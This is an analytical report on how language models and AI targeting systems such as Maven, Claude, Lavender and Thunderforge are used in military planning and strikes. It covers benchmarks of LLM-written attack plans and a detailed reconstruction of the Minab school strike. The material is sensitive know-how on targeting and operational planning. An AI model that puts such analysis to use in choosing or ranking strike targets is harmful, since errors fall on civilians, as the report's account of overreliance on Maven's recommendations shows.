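In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system for military headquarters. Scale AI's partners include Microsoft and Anduril, a weapons company. The system combines language models with simulations so that staff can draft options and then wargame them, initially at the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The contract announcement described what the agency and the contractor hoped to achieve, so it is not evidence that the system's plans are better than a staff's.

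### Plans that are valid only on paper

The last item on the list matters most when the advice will be used against an opponent. For example, a plan might send a bomber through a gap between two radar sites. If the aircraft has enough fuel, the weapon suits the target and the weather, and a tanker is available, a judge would rightly mark the plan as viable. But if the enemy notices the tanker taking off and moves a mobile missile launcher into the gap, the plan fails, even though every fact in it was correct when the software wrote it.

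A long list of options protects against this only if the options don't all share the same weakness. Three hundred variations that use the same gap will fail together. A tool that always puts the same kind of option first also gives the enemy a pattern to learn, as the convoy did by always taking road A. But a tool that writes new options in seconds could help a crew respond after the enemy has moved, which might be its greatest advantage in a real fight.

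### Generated plans against simulated opponents

Researchers have begun to run generated plans against simulated opponents. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) introduced COA-Bench, a set of 50 invented scenarios, and used a simplified battle calculation to decide the winner of each. When the opponent made one random reply, the first side won 92 percent of the scenarios. When the opponent generated eight replies and used the best, the first side won 82 percent, or five fewer scenarios.

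Like the related AdvPlan-Bench, this benchmark rates each reply independently of the plan it answers. No language model wrote any of the plans. Vidra and colleagues also had five simulated specialists propose plans, then revised the two most promising to answer the strongest criticism. The revised plans usually scored higher overall, but the measured reduction in pressure from the opponent was close to zero and could be due to chance.

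*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, in which language models wrote plans for bombers and fighters to destroy a defended command centre in a two-dimensional simulation. Each plan was run against different opponents. One had no model for predicting the attackers' movements. Another used a small language model, trained on earlier simulated battles, to predict where the aircraft would go and direct its defences accordingly. A third used GLM-5, a general-purpose language model without that training. The table averages the success rates in easy and difficult scenarios.

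| Model that wrote the plans | Opponent without prediction | Trained predicting opponent | Opponent run by GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 49% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 49% | 77% |
| GLM-5 | 14% | 13% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 5% | 3% | 50% |

The predicting opponent lowered success in seven of the eight combinations of model and difficulty, and in the eighth the plans already failed every time. Most of these drops, taken individually, are small enough to be due to chance. The choice of opponent mattered more when GLM-5 ran the defence, because plans that otherwise almost always failed then succeeded half the time. Some of those results appear to come from only three runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

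Huang and colleagues' planning system divides the work among language-model agents that find routes, assess them and coordinate the aircraft, while a rule-based checker sends back plans that break physical limits. Against the opponent without prediction, the system succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single model writing the plan in one step. Their headline figure of 19.4 percent is the relative improvement between these rates. Against the predicting opponent, the system succeeded 61 percent of the time, although the two experiments may not have used the same mix of scenarios.

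In another test, researchers ran seven fixed plans against both the opponent without prediction and the one with it. Average success fell from 71 percent to 60 percent when the opponent used prediction, and the ranking of the plans changed. The plan that did best against the opponent without prediction fell from 84 percent to 53 percent and tied for last. The 53 percent figure could come from as few as 15 runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Even so, a staff that chose its plan by testing only against the opponent without prediction would have picked one of the worst plans against the opponent with it.

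Prediction could also hurt the defender. One attack plan's success rate rose from 62 to 90 percent when the defender used a version of the prediction model that gave no extra weight to the bombers, possibly because decoys misled the defence. An adaptive defender is not always more dangerous, and an attacker who knows how the defender makes predictions can exploit that knowledge.

Huang and colleagues also compared ways of judging plans before running them. Human experts ranked seven plans in the same order as the simulation, except that they swapped the top two. A language model's ranking was less accurate. It ranked one plan fourth, but that plan came sixth in the simulation after the predicting defence inflicted heavy losses. Seven plans are a small sample, but the result supports keeping experienced planners in the review.

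The attackers in these simulations had to follow their plan to the end, even after the defence had moved. This isolates the quality of the original plan but does not test fast replanning, which could be the tools' main benefit. A fairer test would let both sides replan and would compare a crew with the tools to one without them.

The Air Force may eventually run something similar. In Losey's *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (2026), Eliahu Niewood, who leads the service's studies and analysis, says that it plans to use AI for both its own side and the enemy's in its wargames. He adds that the service does not yet really know how to include the fog of war. The results with GLM-5 suggest that it will also need to check how well the enemy is simulated, since almost any plan can look good against a poorly simulated one.

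## Reported military and intelligence uses

Armed forces already use language models in operations against real enemies, where they have no set of correct answers to check the output against. Most of the public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, the American military's main platform for combining intelligence and choosing targets, and Claude, the Anthropic model that provided Maven's text functions until autumn 2026. Officials and unnamed sources have described in some detail what these tools do, but have released almost nothing about how often the tools are wrong.

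### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because it wanted software to help analysts, who had far more drone video than they could watch. Palantir, a data company, later built the project's main platform, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use it. The platform collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An operator selects a target, and a separate algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

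Much of the gain from Maven comes from having everything in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk reported by Pirate Wires that the early image models could detect cars and people, but the project still fell short because staff shared findings by whiteboard, PowerPoint and email. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 staff. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and these exercises took place before Maven included Claude.

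Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS describes several tools that use a language model, including one that answers questions about uploaded documents, one that lets staff set up assistants with access to their organisation's information, and one that helps officials work out which secrets they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, says that language models can read thousands of detections from image models, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

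For example, the image software might mark a fuel truck beside the same hangar on six mornings. The language model might receive these detections as six lines of text with times and coordinates, along with an intercepted message about a delivery. It might then write that the hangar is probably in use and deserves a closer look, combining a summary with a forecast. If the software has mistaken a bus for a fuel truck, the language model starts from the wrong label, and its summary may not reveal the mistake.

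Soldiers sometimes call such suggestions "points of interest". The phrase dates from 2022, when an American corps used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets. Officers chose the term to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. The corps sent 267 points of interest on its busiest day. Those suggestions are not evidence about Claude either, since Claude was added to Maven more than two years later.

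### Accuracy figures for image recognition

The published accuracy figures for Maven are also for image recognition. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week after trials began, the first version identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus reports that more than half of the detections in an early deployment in Somalia were wrong.

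These figures come from different sources, but both could be true of the same software. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its marks are wrong. An accuracy figure is hard to use without knowing what its author counted. The training images came mainly from deserts, and the software did worse in other terrain, which is a case of covariate shift.

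Neither figure measures how well a language model summarises a report or ranks a target. People often confuse language models with automated target recognition, and officials can add to the confusion. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, a senior adviser on Army intelligence, praised automated target recognition at a conference in November 2026 and credited "large LLMs" (large language models) in the same answer.

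An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. This is one person's estimate, and it covers speed but not accuracy.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude for the operation through Palantir. Reuters repeated the report but could not immediately verify it. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude both to prepare for the operation and during it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, and Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

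Court records later gave the story some support. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for Pentagon technology, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court media reports connecting the company's concerns to the Maduro raid.

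Some use of Claude is therefore likely, but its role is unknown. It could have been anything from summarising a weather report during the raid to recommending which building to enter. The raid's success is not evidence of the quality of Claude's output until someone establishes what that output was.

### The 2026 Iran war

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). This figure covers targets struck by the whole American force, although many people now cite it as a measure of what Claude did.

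The claim about Claude comes from the Washington Post. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026), a short version of the Post's report, cites three people familiar with Maven. They said that the system was helping to find and prioritise targets and that Claude was part of it. The blog skybrian collected longer extracts, in which two of the sources said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets during planning, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source added that the tools also evaluated strikes afterwards.

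Later accounts merged these claims. The Decoder reported that Claude "helped generate around 1,000 prioritized targets" on the first day. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) makes a similar claim and links to the Post. But the Post's sources said the combined system made hundreds of suggestions before the war. The number of strikes is well supported, and the hundreds of suggestions are moderately supported by two unnamed people. The published extracts do not support the claim that Claude generated 1,000 targets.

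Other accounts describe a smaller role for Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents while Maven suggests targets, and that language models cannot yet plan operations.

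These accounts may describe the same software. A language model could pass an officer's question in ordinary English to a targeting program and write up the list it returns. One observer would say that Claude suggested the targets, and another that it was only the interface. The difference matters for reliability because a model that helps rank targets can make mistakes that a model reporting another program's ranking cannot. Public reports do not establish whether Claude helped rank targets or only reported the results.

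The pace of the war also suggests that much of the targeting work for the first day was done earlier. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That leaves an average of about 325 a day after the first day, a third of the opening rate. According to Albergotti, the United States keeps lists of fixed targets that staff have compiled over decades. Planners could therefore have prepared many of the first 1,000 targets long before the war and chosen from those lists, which is a different task from finding new targets.

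Comparisons with earlier wars are not much clearer. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign's opening nearly double the scale of the assault on Iraq in 2003. If his comparison is right, American forces managed more than half as much in 2003, so the tenfold gain cannot refer to the total number of strikes. It might refer to strikes per member of staff, which would make it a measure of efficiency.

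Cooper gave the clearest official description of the tools in a video quoted by DefenseScoop, saying that they sift data in seconds and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name a model. Claude may not have been the only model used, since a senior Pentagon official later said that the military had used xAI's Grok in the strikes, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) concluded in March that it was unclear exactly how, and how much, the military was using Maven and other AI tools.

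### Logistics, warnings to aircraft and intelligence summaries

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data specialists beside its operations staff when the war began. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, according to the command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One app picks out and summarises diplomatic cables that could affect the command, such as those about a country's restrictions on military flights over its territory. Another summarises the past day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people several hours.

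Both jobs involve writing summaries, so a language model probably does at least part of the work, although Samuelson did not name one. Other apps may be ordinary dashboards. The command still uses some of the prototypes, which is weak evidence that staff find them helpful. The time savings are plausible, but it is hard to check whether the cable tool misses important cables, because staff who read only the summaries will not see what it left out.

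Lieutenant General Michael Conley, commander of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the command uses AI "bots" to convert top-secret threat intelligence to a lower classification and send it to aircrews and drone operators. This takes two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes by hand. Conley said the command had data showing that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*.

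Faster warnings would plausibly save aircraft, since a mobile missile launcher can move and fire in half an hour. But Conley didn't say how many aircraft were saved, and any count would depend on an estimate of how many the enemy would have shot down without the tool. It's also unclear whether the tool uses a language model, so its success may not be evidence about language models. Rewriting a report to hide its source is a language task, but if the reports follow a fixed format, a simple program could copy the location and threat type and drop the rest.

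Analysts also use text models to search and summarise. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from an Indian defence institute, describes two American officers who used a tool from the company Vannevar Labs during exercises to gather public information about other countries and write intelligence reports. But Damchik told the November conference that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". He accepted that AI speeds up research and queries but said it cannot replace human analysis. His statement is useful evidence because officials have little reason to understate what their own tools can do, but it is one official's judgment, and he gave no test results.

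### Israel's targeting systems

Israel's best-known targeting systems are the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel recommends buildings to strike. Lavender uses data about the behaviour and contacts of people in Gaza to score how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. As far as anyone has reported, neither system is a language model.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a check of several hundred had found it right about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would be mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference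 intelligence.

Error rates from military systems in use rarely become public. The rate for Lavender came from unnamed officers, and the checkers could compare its output only with the army's own view of who was a militant. Some mistakes reportedly arose because phones had passed from militants to other people. This is concept shift, because the phone's data looked the same although its user had changed.

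In March 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was developing a chatbot-like tool trained on Arabic phone calls and messages. The unit was still training it in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had entered use. Quoting Lavender's 10 percent error rate as a figure for a military chatbot is a mistake, as is attributing Maven's image-recognition results to Claude.

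### China's use of DeepSeek and other text models

Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers, patents and media reports. IDSA cites reports that the Chinese military uses text models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in hospitals and training programmes. It also describes a military vehicle that combines a DeepSeek model with self-driving software. Driving also depends on cameras and control software, so a successful demonstration would not show how much the text model contributed.

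Other projects relate more directly to command decisions. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT, an intelligence tool, on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Another team used the Chinese models Ernie and Spark to try to predict how enemy commanders would behave. Chinese reports also suggest that DeepSeek could help link sensors to weapons quickly.

These projects show what people in the Chinese military want to build. They are much weaker evidence of what its forces rely on, because researchers publish many systems that nobody adopts, and a military may hide the systems it does adopt. IDSA gives no error rates for any of the projects.

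### What Anthropic and the Pentagon mean by reliability

On 26 February 2026, during a contract dispute, Anthropic's chief executive published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He added that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, mainly because it considered this incompatible with democratic values.

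Anthropic did not object to the uses described above. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. He distinguished advice that a person can reject from a weapon that fires without human involvement. This distinction does not address how reliable the advice is, and Amodei published no error rates for it.

Officials did not really answer the technical argument. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the military. The Pentagon's formal case used "reliable" in a different sense. In his memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards or parameters, and doubted whether the company would let the software keep working in an operation it disliked. These concerns are about the supplier, and a model that stayed available throughout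 a war could still give bad advice.

Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use AI "trapped in amber". In a changing environment, a model without updates becomes outdated, but each new version may behave differently on tasks that staff had already tested.

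The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon could exclude Claude. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge in California had found a parallel designation unlawful a month earlier. Neither ruling was based on how often Claude makes mistakes, and both may face further appeals. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude, later than planned because it was built into so many systems. The Pentagon has expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

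The change also makes the record of the Iran war less useful, because Claude's results, good or bad, are only weak evidence of how its successors will perform. The Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's capacity to test them has not kept up.

### How stable the tasks are and how soon errors appear

Users can learn much more from past performance in some of these uses than in others. It helps most when the task stays the same and someone soon learns whether the output was right. The table sorts the uses by these two conditions, starting with the easiest to trust.

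| Use | Type of model | How stable the task is | When errors appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transport summary | Probably text | Very stable | Within a day, if staff check the movement records |
| Summaries of cables | Probably text | Fairly stable, though subjects change | Within days, or never if the tool omits a cable |
| Marking objects in images | Image | Changes with terrain and camouflage | At once for false marks, if someone looks; much later for missed objects |
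| Threat warnings to aircraft | Not stated | Format is stable, but threats move | Within minutes if an unreported missile launcher fires; otherwise often never |
| Suggesting and ranking targets | Mixed; text model's share disputed | Unstable, because the enemy moves and deceives | After weeks, or never |
| Interpreting enemy intentions | Text | Very unstable | After months, or never |

If the daily summary lists 12 late aircraft and the records show 15, a clerk can find the mistake that morning. After a few weeks of these checks, the command would have a useful estimate of the tool's error rate and could fix the tool or stop using it.

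Target ranking provides much poorer feedback. Pictures taken after a strike can show that a missile hit the intended building, but not necessarily what the building was for, or whether destroying another one would have mattered more. If the same AI tools also evaluate the strike, as one of the Post's sources said, they may repeat the original mistake. An outdated record that labels a building a barracks would make the strike look successful. Learning methods such as Hedge need information about the loss from each choice, which may never be available here.

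Uses lower in the table also have higher stakes, so results are easiest to obtain for the uses where mistakes matter least. A year of accurate transport summaries would be a good reason to trust the same model's summaries the next year, but not its ranking of targets.

### Why error rates are rare and successes common

Secrecy is the simplest reason for the silence. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. An army also has a good reason to hide its error rates, because an enemy who knew that a system often missed vehicles under trees would hide vehicles there. These reasons don't justify some of the silence as easily. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the Pentagon's AI office to publish as much as it used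 to.

The people who speak publicly about these tools usually have a reason to report good news. Commanders describe them to the legislators who fund them, and companies describe them to customers. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 financial year. Senators at a hearing are more likely to be told about a tool that saved an aircraft than about one that staff quietly abandoned, though the success stories may still be true.

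Even a military willing to disclose its tools' error rates would often not know them. Calculating an error rate requires correct answers for a representative sample of cases, including cases where the tool raised no alarm. To be 95 percent confident that a tool is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, evaluators would need to check about 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. Checking that many transport summaries might take a few weeks, but checking target recommendations would mean investigating 300 sites in enemy territory, and the enemy might change its behaviour before the evaluators finished.

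Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, considers failure to assess the results of AI-assisted operations a greater risk than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without that assessment, he argues, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Speed is much easier to measure, because it can be timed without establishing the truth. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November. The number of targets struck is therefore a poor measure of whether the advice was good. The lack of a victory does not prove that the targets were badly chosen,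 since a war's outcome depends on far more than its target list.

Writers who lack operational figures tend to use figures from other settings. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test in which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That test dates from April 2025 and asks models to answer from memory, so it is a poor guide to how a newer model would summarise a report it is given. Outsiders learn most about errors in real operations when the damage is too visible to hide, as when an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war.

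## The Minab school strike and the outdated target record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). American target records still listed the building as military when the war began. By late October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' unnamed sources, satellite images, human rights groups and a United Nations mission.

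### How the school stayed on the target list

The New York Times (2026) reviewed satellite images and found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, the building gained three public entrances, and a sports field and other play areas appeared on the asphalt. The walls were painted blue and pink.

The correct label for the building had changed from military to civilian. This was a concept shift, but anyone who compared an image from 2013 with a recent one had a good chance of noticing it.

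At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record.

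The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab record was therefore unlikely to be a rare exception.

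The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees MIDB, passed the record to Central Command with the school building coded as a military target. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. As of March, investigators did not know why nobody had done so.

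Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the decision to bypass these alerts to senior commanders. Two of the sources said the commanders did it for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

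### The strike and the death toll

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, collected accounts of the first missile hitting at about 11.16 or 11.20. The school had begun sending children home, but many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A teacher in the yard described a second missile less than a minute after the first.

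Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate guided munitions and had not gone astray. The missiles therefore probably hit the building that planners had chosen, and the mistake was in choosing it.

Official death tolls were at first far too low and then too high. Within hours of the strike, state broadcaster IRIB reported 40 dead and Minab's governor reported 51 students killed, according to Airwars. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, according to The New York Times. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports this as the total number of dead, while CNN reports it as the number of children killed and adds 14 adults. On 9 April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, made up of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a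 pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The revision is credible because Iranian officials had no obvious reason to lower the number.

Airwars has since identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The UN mission reported the same two figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The two counts may rely partly on the same lists of names, so they may not be fully independent.

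### Competing accounts of the cause

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, recounts that in May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and that in June Trump said nobody had done it on purpose. Unnamed officials gave journalists much fuller explanations.

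| Account | Why the military struck a school | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | Officers used outdated data that nobody had double-checked | Officials thought it an unlikely cause |
| Albergotti, 18 March | Analysts missed visible changes and public information | Not to blame |
| The Decoder, on the Los Angeles Times | An analyst's note sat in an unlinked tool | Not named as a cause |
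| Cohen, July | Commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Not mentioned |
| EconoTimes, on Bloomberg | The record was wrong, and some staff trusted Maven too much | Maven recommended the site |

These accounts agree that the record was out of date, and they are mostly compatible. The officials who spoke in March ruled out new technology as the cause of the error, less than two weeks after the strike and before the inquiry had finished. Bloomberg's sources later said that the military's records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg does not claim that software invented the target. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list for years, which is also compatible because Maven could have recommended sites from that list.

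The disagreement is over how much difference the software made once it had the wrong label. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is a formal finding or the opinion of some participants without seeing the review. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That would not rule out overreliance, because people can approve a recommendation without checking it.

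The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to hold American forces responsible for an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The mission considered this worse than negligence because, in its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. If CNN is right that commanders bypassed warnings, that supports the mission's view, because the warnings would have told them there might be a problem. But American officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information, so it had to judge what they knew without their account.

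AsiaOne also reports the mission's statement that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The New York Times, Albergotti and Cohen do not mention a commander. If the mission is right, planners had a reason to strike besides the old record, and correcting the record might not have saved the school. The claim about the commander needs confirmation.

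### Four possible failures

People who describe Minab as a case of "outdated AI" can mean several different things, and each would need a different remedy.

| Possible failure | Remedy | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was old | Update the database and link it to other tools | Strong |
| The model's built-in knowledge was old | Use a newer model or give it current documents | None |
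| The software did not show how old its inputs were | Show dates and warnings beside each recommendation | Mixed |
| Reviewers had too little time | Add reviewers, cut the number of targets or start later | Moderate |

The evidence that the target record was outdated is strong because anyone with the satellite images can confirm that the building had changed years before the strike, so the claim does not depend only on unnamed officials.

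No published account suggests that a language model's training cutoff contributed to the strike. The wrong label came from a database, so even a model trained that morning would have received it. Retrieval, the usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge, would not have helped if it had fetched this record, and could have replaced a model's correct general knowledge about Minab with an official document that was wrong.

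CNN reported that the platform contained alerts about the age of its data, which is evidence that the software did not hide it. But the reports do not establish whether the alerts also appeared in Maven, or whether the officers who approved the strike saw them. An alert about age is also a weak signal if most records trigger it. The 2019 note would have been far more useful because it described what had changed at this building.

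Several reports suggest that the review was rushed. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

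However, there may have been enough time to check the targets. If comparing old and new images of one target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or five hours each for 100 analysts. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with military commands. Those analysts have other work, and some targets would take much longer than half an hour. But the United States chose when to start the war, so commanders could have delayed it to finish the checks. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

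More time would also have helped little if reviewers had spent it on the wrong material. Albergotti reports that people normally review planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare older and newer pictures of the site. A reviewer who saw only a current picture and the label "IRGC" had little reason to request that comparison. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has established whether Central Command used it for this strike, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

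Human approval is weak protection by itself. People approved the Minab strike, but their approval could have protected the school only if someone had checked evidence other than the target record. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

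### What one partly secret case can establish

The Minab strike shows that an outdated label can go uncorrected by people and software and lead to a missile strike, even after an analyst has noticed the change. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, so one known error gives a rate of 0.1 percent, but the true rate could be much higher. Reporters investigated Minab because so many children died there. If another outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the public would probably never have heard of it.

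The case also cannot show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. They happened before AI, too. In 1999, an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. According to The New York Times, George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because staff were spread thin.

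The secrecy makes it hard to weigh the remaining explanations. Officials who blame human error may want to protect software that the Pentagon is expanding, while staff who blame commanders or software may want to protect their own agency. Several outlets may also have relied on the same people, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The military appears to have skipped one of its usual checks. A "battle damage assessment" normally has three stages. The first two, which establish what a weapon hit and how badly, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence about a strike. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official replied that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace it, because the case needed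 people from outside the agencies involved.

That investigation went to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said in interviews, although this information could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran. The official said the delay allowed investigators to look further into failures that went back years. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections.

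Publishing a few facts would settle much of the argument, including whether the officers who saw Maven's recommendation also saw a warning that the target record was old, and how many other targets had the same warning. If 900 of 1,000 targets had one, it was almost no help in deciding which buildings to check first, and the whole target list needed work before the war. If only 20 had one, a single analyst could have checked them in about a day, and bypassing the warnings would be much harder to excuse.

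### Whether AI would have caught the error

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. A closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, might have revealed the school. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person.

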